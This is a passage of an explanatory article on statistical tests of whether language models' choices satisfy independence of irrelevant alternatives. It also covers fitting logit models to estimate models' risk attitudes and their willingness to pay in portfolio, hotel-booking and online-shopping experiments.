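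Statistical Horizons, a statistics training site, explains the test with the US presidential election of 1992, when Bill Clinton, George H. W. Bush and Ross Perot were on the ballot in every state. An analyst fits a logit model of all three candidates on voters' characteristics, then removes the people who voted for Perot and fits Clinton against Bush alone. If b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients from the full and the reduced data, and V₁ and V₂ are their estimated covariance matrices, the test statistic is

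H = (b₂ − b₁)ᵀ (V₂ − V₁)⁻¹ (b₂ − b₁)

With a single coefficient, H is the squared difference between the estimates divided by the difference between their variances. For example, an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10 might become 0.70 with a standard error of 0.14. H is then 0.04/0.0096, or 4.2, which is above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the test rejects IIA.

The voters who remain still had Perot on their ballots, so the data contain no choices from a menu of two. The test can detect a failure of IIA only through the way the model uses the voters' characteristics. If the only characteristic is the voter's sex, the full model reproduces the observed shares for each sex exactly. Dropping the Perot voters doesn't change Clinton's share relative to Bush's within each sex, so the two sets of coefficients are identical and the test can't reject IIA, even if IIA is false.

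The statistic can also be negative, which should be impossible for a squared distance. If the second standard error in the example had been 0.095 instead of 0.14, H would be about −41. Vijverberg (2011) traces the problem to an improper variance matrix, which can make the test misleading even when the statistic is positive.

Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, used simulations to examine the three most commonly discussed tests. The tests often rejected IIA when it held, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it did not. Fry and Harris (1998), in *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, applied six tests to sentencing decisions in British magistrates' courts and found that the result depended on the test and the variant used.

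These problems matter little to someone who can query a language model directly, but they matter to a company that wants to test a shopping agent from its logs. The menus in those logs vary, but a product may appear on a menu because the customer asked for something different, and the different request could explain why the agent chose differently.

### How much data a general test needs

Seshadri and Ugander derived a lower bound on the number of choices any test needs to detect every possible violation of IIA above a given size. If the menus under test overlap densely enough, the bound grows at least with the square root of d, the sum of the menus' sizes. If the test covers every menu that n options can form, d is about n × 2^(n−1), and the bound grows exponentially with n. Going from 10 options to 20 raises it about 45-fold, and going from 20 to 40 raises it about another 1,450-fold.

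The number is so large because a violation can occur on any menu. A chooser might follow the logit model on every menu except one particular menu of seventeen options, so a tester who doesn't know which menu to check has to sample them all. If the test covers only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to the number of options. (On pairs, IIA requires that odds multiply, as discussed in the earlier sections.) These bounds are for the worst case, and a test can still find a large violation on a menu chosen in advance. A tester should therefore start from the menus the agent will face, since no feasible test could show that it satisfies IIA in general.

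Another way to reduce the data needed is to assume that violations take a simple form. In a model by Seshadri and colleagues, each option can raise or lower the value of each other option by a fixed amount whenever both are on the menu. With ten options, the logit model has 9 free parameters, this model has 89, and a model that allows any violation has 4,097. Because the logit model is a special case of this model, an analyst can fit both and test whether the larger one fits significantly better. In simulations where IIA held, this test rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, in line with its 5% significance level. The same test with the fully general model rejected IIA far too often.

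The simpler model needs menus of at least two sizes, because no number of choices from three-option menus alone can identify its parameters.

### IIA scores for twelve models

In their portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. IIA scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1. Models scored lower on IIA than on any other diagnostic except reflexivity, which measures position bias.

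The table adds two columns calculated from the published figures. One is the implied shift, ln(2/index − 1), which reverses the formula for the index. The other divides that shift by the model's scale, which is how much one percentage point of extra return moves the log-odds. This gives the change in expected return that would have had the same effect.

| Model | IIA index | Implied shift in log-odds | Scale | Shift in points of return |
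|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
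| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

The conversion is approximate, because each published score is an average over many menus and the formula is not linear.

### What the index measures

The ranking is very different in the last column. Gemma 4 has the worst index, yet its shift in value is among the smallest, while the smaller Llama 3.1 falls from first to tenth. The index depends on absolute log-odds, and a model with a high scale turns any change in value into a large change in log-odds. The smaller Llama 3.1 scores well on the index largely because it responds weakly to everything, including return and risk.

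Whether the added portfolio affects Gemma 4 or Llama more depends on which column we use. If each model is indifferent between the original two options, Gemma 4's shift of 2.7 takes a choice from 50% to 94%, while Llama's shift of 0.16 takes it only to 54%. But the added portfolio can change which of the two Gemma 4 favours only if they are within about 1.8 points of return of each other, compared with 4.1 points for Llama. Gemma 4's favourite should therefore change on fewer menus than Llama's.

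The index also doesn't account for how close the original choice was, so a fall from 99.97% to 99.5% gets the same score as a rise from 50% to 94%. It doesn't record direction either, so it can't distinguish a model whose preference strengthens from one whose preference reverses.

Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of the smaller Llama 3.1 towards the same preferences at scales of 1, 2 and 4, and the index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496. Scale explains only part of this fall, because adding the third portfolio also shifted values more in the models trained to respond more strongly. If it had shifted values by the same amount at every scale, the index at scale 4 would have been about 0.80.

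Adding an option may also change the scale. If a model responded 20% less strongly to every difference in value when the menu was longer, log-odds of 8 would fall to 6.4 and log-odds of 1 to 0.8. The index would show a violation on both menus, although the model still valued the options in the same way. A tester can check for this by plotting the log-odds from menus of three against those from pairs. If the points lie on a straight line through zero, only the scale has changed. Scatter around the line means the third option has changed the relative values.

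Sampling noise also lowers the score for some of the closed models. The researchers sampled the Anthropic and OpenAI models 50 times on each menu of three. With 50 answers on each of two menus and even odds, a chooser who satisfied IIA would score about 0.85 on average, because the index counts chance differences in either direction as violations. More lopsided odds would lower that average further. This does not affect the open-weight models, because the researchers read their scores directly.

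Buchanan and Foster's figures give a correlation of only about 0.24 between the position bias and IIA scores across the twelve models. They nevertheless describe the scores as strongly related and suggest that position bias and failures of IIA share a cause. Gemma 2 treated identical portfolios fairly evenly but scored 0.327 on IIA, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had extreme position bias but scored 0.802. Some correlation would be expected anyway, because a high scale lowers both scores.

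Rewording the prompt changed the scores but not the overall pattern. Gemma 4's score rose from 0.122 to 0.281 with a table-like prompt and to 0.260 with a neutral rephrasing, but it was still the lowest among the open-weight models with both prompts.

### The Jev study

In the most thorough test so far, in October 2026, Rajput and colleagues gave a classifier called Jev short texts and asked which label fitted each one, for example which of 77 kinds of request a bank customer was making. Every question has a right answer, so the results show how Jev's probabilities depend on the list of options, not whether it has preferences or what they are. The researchers registered their hypotheses, materials and analysis before they began, and made 299,463 calls to the service.

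For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev found most plausible. The main analysis covers 647 texts for which both labels had a probability of at least 5%. The researchers measured the log-odds with only A and B on the list, and again after adding one of five kinds of option. The table gives the typical size of the shift after subtracting noise, for the banking requests and for a broader set of 150 kinds of request. The last column is the average shift with its sign, where a positive number favours the correct label:

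| Added option | Banking requests | Broader requests | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

All ten shifts were larger than chance would explain. The log-odds typically varied by 0.15 to 0.17 between runs of the same menus, and adding an unrelated topic moved them only a little more than that, although the topic itself received at most 0.1% of the probability. For most of the added options, the average shift is much smaller than the typical size because shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled.

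Jev reports probabilities only in steps of 0.01, which could exaggerate the shifts. When B's probability goes from 0.05 to 0.06, the log-odds move by about 0.17, even with the small constant the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. But the pattern was much the same when they kept only texts for which B had a probability of at least 0.10, where a step changes the log-odds less. The effect also did not weaken when they replaced the label names with neutral ones, such as "Option 37", and moved the meaning into a description.

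The label similar to B took probability mainly from B, whereas a decoy effect would have raised B's probability. This was not a test of decoys, though, because the similar labels were not worse versions of B. The effect also depended on the added label's position. Adding the label similar to B changed the log-odds by +0.18 when it came first in the list and by +0.10 when it came last.

Across all the banking texts, adding a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 15% of cases, and adding another kind of option changed it in 5% to 6%. On the texts for which both labels were plausible, the rates were higher, at 31% for paraphrases and 14% to 16% for other options.

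### A clone between two theories

The paraphrase of B served as the clone. Before it joined the list, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656 and B had 0.344. The table compares the result with what each theory predicts:

| | Correct label | Wrong label B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit model | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

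The predictions for B and its paraphrase are approximate, because the averages cover texts with different starting probabilities.

With Jev, the correct label kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the share that it divided with B, instead of the half that the theory predicts. The log-odds of the correct label against B rose by 0.365, which is 53% of the 0.69 rise that elimination by aspects predicts. The log-odds of the correct label against B and the paraphrase together fell by 0.110, whereas the logit model predicts a fall of 0.69. Neither theory passed the test that the researchers had set in advance.

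Jev also treated the two wordings less evenly than the averages suggest. In a quarter of cases, it gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original label. A user who adds a synonym to a list may therefore change which wording gets the highest probability, even if the right answer is barely affected.

### Longer menus

In a further experiment, Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list to as many as 255 options. They kept A and B in the first two positions and filled the rest either with unrelated labels, such as names of emotions, or with other labels from the same set until those ran out:

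| Options on the list | Shift with unrelated labels | Shift with related labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

The shift grew each time the list doubled. A log-odds shift of 1 down or up could turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, so a threshold that works for one list may fail on another. With 255 options, the unrelated labels also lowered the correct label's log-odds by 0.31 on average and reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

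Only options for the same question had this effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.001. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of the dependence on the list, but lowered accuracy.

The researchers compared Jev to two models that they ran on their own hardware. Kev-4B scores each option without seeing the others and then converts the scores to probabilities, so it should satisfy IIA by design. The other baseline is Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the small language model mentioned earlier, which had all the options in its prompt. The accuracy figures cover only texts on which both A and B were plausible:

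| System | Shift from one added option | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B came closest to satisfying IIA but lost the most accuracy as the list grew, because each extra label takes a share of the probability, however irrelevant it is. Jev violated IIA but lost less accuracy on long lists. Passing the test is therefore not a goal in itself for a classifier. A label's meaning can depend on the other labels available, and a system that takes them into account may answer better.

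The study covers one version of Jev and one kind of task. A language model also checked the added labels. The researchers estimate that about 15 of the labels similar to A or B may have been plausible answers, which would slightly exaggerate those shifts.

### A second classifier

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) repeated the test in November 2026 on Laya, an open model that does the same kind of task. They built each menu by adding options to the previous one, and tracked the raw scores of the correct label and one fixed rival. The gap between the two scores widened by 0.24 to 0.54 per doubling of the menu in the released model, and by 0.80 to 2.07 in a version they had trained further.

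The larger figures partly reflect the scale of the raw scores. Laya's software divides the retrained version's raw scores by 5 before it calculates probabilities, so the log-odds that a user sees rise by only 0.16 to 0.41 per doubling.

For the released model, the software divides the raw scores by a number that depends on the length of the menu: 1.91 for two options, 1 for six to ten, and 0.5 for more than ten. Suppose the raw scores of two options differed by 3.6 on every menu. Their log-odds would be 1.9 on a menu of two, 3.6 on a menu of eight and 7.2 on a menu of twelve. The output would violate IIA badly even though the raw scores satisfied it. Khan and colleagues avoided this by converting the probabilities back to raw scores. Someone testing a closed service can't do this unless the provider discloses the adjustment.

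Adding options to Laya's menus made the correct label more likely to be chosen relative to its rival, whereas long lists of unrelated options had made the correct label less likely to be chosen in Jev. The researchers did not control how similar the added options were, so the two results may not conflict.

They also checked how well choices from pairs predict choices from the full menu. They counted a prediction as correct if the right label beat each of its rivals separately. On the longest menus in this comparison, the predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Any chooser with a stable favourite would pass this test, so the result is weaker support for IIA than it may seem. When the researchers used the pairwise odds to predict the probability of the correct label, which does require IIA, their predictions were off by 9 to 23 points on average. In 22%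 to 38% of the errors on full menus, the correct label had won all of its pairs.

These figures come from one family of models and from texts that another language model wrote and labelled.

### Decoys

Researchers have tested decoys mostly on older models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts a design that Joel Huber and colleagues used on people in 1982. A model first chooses between two comparable brands. The researchers then add a decoy, a third brand that is worse than Brand 2 in every respect but not worse than Brand 1, and check whether the model switches from Brand 1 to Brand 2. Counting only switches makes the test insensitive. If the decoy cut Brand 1's share of the choices between the original two from 80% to 60%, the log-odds would fall by almost 1, but Brand 1 would still be the usual choice.

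*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recruitment decisions. Both models became more likely to pick a candidate when the list included a decoy, another candidate who was similar but worse. When the qualifications were numbers, the effect was strongest if the favoured candidate was better than the decoy in every respect. There was also some evidence of a less consistent effect from "phantom" decoys, candidates who are listed but unavailable.

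GPT-4 also tended to favour compromises, more than GPT-3.5 did. If one candidate has the best test score, another has the most experience, and a third is in between on both, the presence of the other two makes the third more likely to be chosen. The same tendency can lower a candidate's chances when someone with a more balanced record is added to the options.

The results depended on how the decoy compared with the other candidates. In the researchers' initial experiment on hiring a mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed no decoy effect. Experiments on people have also found that a decoy with poorly chosen attributes can have no effect or even the reverse effect. If a single decoy fails to influence an agent, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't be steered, and a tester needs to vary how much worse the decoy is and in which respects.

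GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models might do better. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026) gives some reason to doubt this, although it tested cues in the prompt, not added options. It measured how much more often models chose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical use. Larger models in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families were not reliably less sensitive to the cue. Reasoning before the choice did not reduce the effect in Qwen 3, and significantly increased it in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google were more sensitive on average than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

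## Estimating what a model values from its choices

Tests of transitivity and IIA show whether a language model's choices are consistent, but not how much of one thing it would give up for another. To estimate that, researchers fit a logit model to its choices between options that differ in known ways. They have used this method to estimate how much return language models give up to avoid risk, how much the models would pay for a better hotel room, and how large a price increase cancels out the effect of a "best seller" label.

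### Fitting a logit model

The analyst starts by writing value as a formula. Suppose a shopping agent chooses between two pairs of headphones that differ in price and star rating. If each star adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and each dollar takes a fixed amount away, the log-odds of choosing the first pair over the second are

a × (difference in stars) − c × (difference in dollars)

Suppose the agent chooses the first pair 27% of the time when it costs $10 more and has the same rating. The log-odds are −1, so c, the drop in log-odds per extra dollar, is 0.1. If the agent chooses the first pair 73% of the time when it costs $10 more and has one more star, the log-odds are +1. The extra star has raised them by 2, so a, the increase in log-odds per extra star, is 2.

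Real experiments have many more menus than coefficients, and no single formula fits every menu exactly. The analyst therefore looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If y of the n answers to a menu chose the first option, and the formula gives that option probability p, the menu contributes

y ln p + (n − y) ln(1 − p)

and a computer searches for the coefficients with the highest total. If 27 of 100 answers to the first menu chose the more expensive headphones, this sum is −58.3 for c = 0.1 and −60.9 for c = 0.05. The answers are about 13 times as probable under the first value. An analyst who can read the log-odds directly can skip this step and fit the formula by ordinary regression.

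Each coefficient depends on both how much the agent values an attribute and how strongly it responds to differences in general. If one agent has coefficients of 2 for stars and 0.1 for price, an agent with the same values that responded twice as strongly to every difference would have coefficients of 4 and 0.2. Dividing the star coefficient by the price coefficient gives $20 per star for both agents. This ratio is the agent's willingness to pay for a star, the price increase that would exactly cancel the benefit of one more star. Ratios can therefore be compared between models that differ in how consistently they choose.

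The attributes also have to vary independently. If every extra star came with a $10 higher price, we could estimate only a − 10c, which is 1 here. Coefficients of 2 and 0.1 would then fit no better than 1 and 0, even though the second pair would mean that the agent ignores price. An experimenter can avoid this by writing menus that combine stars and prices in other ways. Menus on which the choice is close are the most useful, since lopsided choices require many more answers for the same precision.

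### Risk aversion in twelve models

In their portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster used the formula

V = m − b(s² + m²)

where m is the expected return and s the standard deviation, both in percent. The sum s² + m² is the average of the squared return, so V is the average satisfaction of an investor who gets x − bx² from a return of x. A positive b means the chooser is averse to risk, zero means it cares only about expected return, and a negative b means it seeks risk.

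Take a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 14% and 35%. The sums s² + m² are 289 and 1,421. The riskier portfolio therefore offers 6 more points of return, and its value differs from the other's by 6 − 1,132b. A chooser with b = 0.0053 would be indifferent. The published estimates for two of the models give:

| | Qwen 3 (14B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|
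| b | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Extra value of the riskier portfolio | 2.60 | −3.06 |
| Scale | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| Log-odds of choosing it | 1.65 | −0.76 |
| Probability of choosing it | 0.84 | 0.32 |

(With the less rounded estimate of 0.0033, Qwen 3's probability is 0.81.) Two investors who gave the same instruction to different models would therefore tend to get different portfolios.

To estimate b for the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster chose 680 pairs in which neither portfolio dominated the other and in which return and risk varied widely and nearly independently. They corrected the log-odds for position bias and regressed them on the differences in m and in s² + m². The coefficient on the difference in m is the scale, and b is the negative of the other coefficient divided by the scale. For the closed models, they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times in both layouts and used maximum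 likelihood.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of b ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. For a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, Qwen 3 (8B) would need about 0.2 percentage points of extra return to accept one more point of standard deviation, and Ministral 3 would need about 0.9.

The formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds, partly because the researchers chose menus with large differences. On randomly drawn pairs from the same grid, it accounted for only 48% to 71%. The estimates of b stayed within about 12% of the originals, but the scale rose in all seven models, by 7% to 47%. If the formula were exactly right, the scale would not depend on which pairs the researchers used. In the example above, using the estimates from the random pairs would raise Qwen 3's predicted probability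 of choosing the riskier portfolio from 0.81 to 0.91. The ratio is therefore more dependable than any single predicted probability.

### Changing the wording

Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation with their compact, table-like prompt and their neutral rephrasing. The portfolios and the question were the same, but some of the estimates changed a great deal:

| Model | b, original prompt | b, compact prompt | b, neutral rephrasing |
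|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

The compact prompt cut the estimate for the smaller Llama 3.1 by a factor of 60, leaving the model close to risk-neutral. The standard error of the reduced estimate is about 0.0001, so the estimate may not differ from zero.

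How much this matters depends on the sampling temperature. For the two portfolios above, the smaller Llama's predicted probability of choosing the riskier one rises only from 0.46 to 0.53, because its scale is low. But at a temperature of zero, the same change would reverse its choice every time. Gemma 2, Ministral 3 and the smaller Llama all have estimates on both sides of 0.0053, so which of these two portfolios each model favours depends on the wording.

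Reasoning before answering also changed the estimates for the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. With reasoning, b fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral 3, but rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3. Every estimate stayed positive even as its size changed, so there is much stronger evidence that the models are risk averse in this task than there is for how risk averse they are.

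### Is the preference innate?

Buchanan and Foster set out to measure the default preference a model shows when it answers directly and the instructions leave the choice open. This is narrower than the word "innate" in their title suggests. Developers had already trained these models to answer users, which may have shaped the default.

Further training can change a model's estimated b. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama 3.1 to bring its log-odds close to those of a chooser with a specified value of b. On menus not used in training, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. They report that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. Their published standard errors imply that neither does, although the misses are too small to matter to an investor.

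A prompt can also specify a risk attitude without training. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses seven system prompts to vary models' risk attitudes, from an absolute preference for certainty to an absolute preference for the largest possible gain.

A stronger case for calling a risk attitude "innate" would require the same attitude to appear across different tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tests for this in three tasks, including steering a drone and allocating clinical care. It fits a version of the logit model for graded answers, which separates how strongly a language model responds to rising risk from how cautious it is overall. The paper hypothesizes that such attitudes come from the human writing in the training data and from human feedback. If so, even a consistent attitude would be learned.

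Choices also can't show whether a model itself values safety or is predicting that a typical investor would. "Default risk attitude under this prompt" is a more accurate name for b than "innate preference".

### Paying for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated language models' willingness to pay for six features of a hotel room. They combined the features with five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 to make 480 possible rooms, then paired the rooms at random into 240 choices. In the prompt, they told the model that a user relied on it to make all their decisions, and asked it to answer with only A or B.

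For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fitted coefficients were 9.94 for access to the hotel club and −13.25 for price. Before fitting, the researchers had divided each attribute by its standard deviation, which was 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature and HK$566 for price. Club access therefore adds 9.94/0.5, or 19.9, to the log-odds, and each Hong Kong dollar subtracts 13.25/566, or 0.0234. Dividing the first by the second gives about HK$849, the price increase that would offset the effect of club access.

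The next table averages the published estimates over the two orders in which the researchers presented each pair. The last column gives estimates for people, which Masiero and colleagues published in 2015 for a medium-sized hotel in Hong Kong:

| Feature (HK$) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
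| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

All three models put a lower price on the view than people did, and a higher price on club access and free cancellation. A model that booked for a typical guest in that study would therefore often pick the wrong room. The comparison is rough, because the human figures are a decade older and come from hotel guests with their own budgets.

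The length of the descriptions accounts for part of the difference. The prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails but gave no further detail about the view. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the club, its estimated value fell by almost half in all three models. When they added sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour, the value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. A hotel could therefore raise the price an agent will pay by writing a longer description.

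Information about the user had even larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, nearly 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The estimate is so large because price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, and the calculation divides by the price coefficient, which was then close to zero. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so even Llama's estimate of HK$1,701 in the table is larger than any price difference in the data.

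When the user was a student travelling on a small budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Maximum likelihood then gives no finite estimate of the price coefficient, because a more negative value always fits slightly better. The other two models chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time, and some of their willingness-to-pay estimates were negative, as if they would pay to avoid a harbour view. When Reusens and colleagues added three examples of expensive past choices to the business description, Gemini's price coefficient turned positive, which made willingness to pay meaningless.

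They also left out several smaller models on which the method did not work. One, Llama 3.2 (3B), always picked the first room. The remaining results show that some larger models have interpretable trade-offs, but not how common such trade-offs are.

The main experiments used a temperature of zero, so the randomness in the fitted model represents what the formula doesn't explain about the differences between menus, not randomness in the answers. A high scale in such a study means the formula predicts the choices well.

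### Choosing from a page of products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied larger menus. They built a simulated online shop called ACES and asked agents to buy something that would suit a typical person. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings from one category, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, they created 500 versions of the page, randomizing positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts.

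They then fitted a conditional logit model with a coefficient for each of these features. It also has a separate constant for each product, which captures anything about the listing that stayed fixed. The model uses the logarithm of price, so willingness to pay comes out as a percentage. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.060 and log price has one of −1.623. A price increase cancels the badge when it multiplies the price by exp(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, so the badge is worth 92% of the price. The same calculation for the other published coefficients gives:

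| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The researchers kept their price changes small enough not to alter the market fundamentally, so the largest figures in the table are probably extrapolations beyond the prices they tested. The direction of each effect is better established than its exact size in money.

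The models also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and strong position effects remained when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. A seller or shopper who relied on estimates from the preview would have expected the official release to favour the wrong row.

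The wording of listings also mattered. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, and then tested the models again on the same 200 page layouts. The product's share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Most individual changes were not statistically significant, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

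### Comparing agents with people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people who faced the same choices. Its system, ABxLab, changes web pages before an agent sees them. In over 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between two products open in separate browser tabs. The researchers either added one of ten persuasive messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", to one product or left both unchanged. They also recruited 30 people to make 50 choices each.

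They reported how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points. The table shows their results for people and for three of the models:

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |

For people, only the message had a statistically significant effect. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive than people to such features. The agents' choice probabilities do change far more, but this could come from a higher scale as well as from stronger preferences. Relative to their response to price, people responded to the message at least as strongly as GPT-5 did, although the human estimates are too imprecise to settle the comparison. The human figures are also averages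 across 30 people, and if some of them had opposite tastes, the group would look less sensitive than its members.

The size of each effect also depended on what else differed between the products. When Cherep and colleagues used pairs with equal ratings, the effect of a lower price on GPT-5 rose from 24.5 points to 75.5. They suggest that agents follow a hierarchy of rules, using price mainly when ratings don't determine the choice.

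A logit chooser with fixed values would show almost the same change. Suppose a higher rating adds 3 to the log-odds, a lower price adds 2, and the cheaper product has the higher rating half the time. The chooser then picks the cheaper product 99% of the time when it also has the higher rating and 27% when the other product does, for an average of 63%. The effect of price is the difference between this and the more expensive product's 37%, or 26 points. With equal ratings, the chooser picks the cheaper product 88% of the time, and the effect is 76 points. The change in GPT-5's choices is therefore not evidence against constant trade-offs.

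Another of their experiments is evidence against the simplest formula. When they varied the size of the differences in price and rating, doubling the price had only a modest effect on choices, and an extra point of rating rarely had a significant one. The agents seem to have responded more to which product was cheaper or better rated than to the size of the gap, so a coefficient per dollar or per star would describe such choices badly.

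User instructions also changed the trade-offs abruptly. When the prompt mentioned that the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always chose the recommended product, and price and rating had little effect.

### What a sales message is worth

Choice rates stop being informative when a message is so effective that the agent always chooses the product. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo solved this by raising the product's price until the agent chose it only half the time, and they call that price increase the message's price-equivalent. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and counterbalancing the order.

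For GPT-4o and headphones, some of the results were:

| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| It has a printed serial number | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few are left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| It is the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the rival's description said 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

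When prices were equal, the serial number looked as persuasive as the best-seller claim because nothing else distinguished the products. A small price difference was enough to cancel its effect. The model chose the product with the last message less often than the one with the claim about stock, but the last message was worth about fourteen times as much as that claim.

A price-equivalent is a message's effect on the model's choices divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so it can be high because the message has a strong effect or because price has a weak one. A recommendation from audio experts had a price-equivalent of 19.8% for GPT-4o but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, even though both favoured the recommended product at equal prices. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's low figure to its strong response to price. Amazon's Nova Micro responded weakly to price. It chose the more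 expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, and it kept choosing a product with a strong best-seller claim at more than double the price.

The researchers don't call their measure willingness to pay, because the experiment gave no budget and little information about the customer, and a model may treat a high price as a sign of quality. The measured values also varied, with the best-seller claim worth 10% for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another. Rephrasing the question changed the values of strong messages by up to about 8 points.

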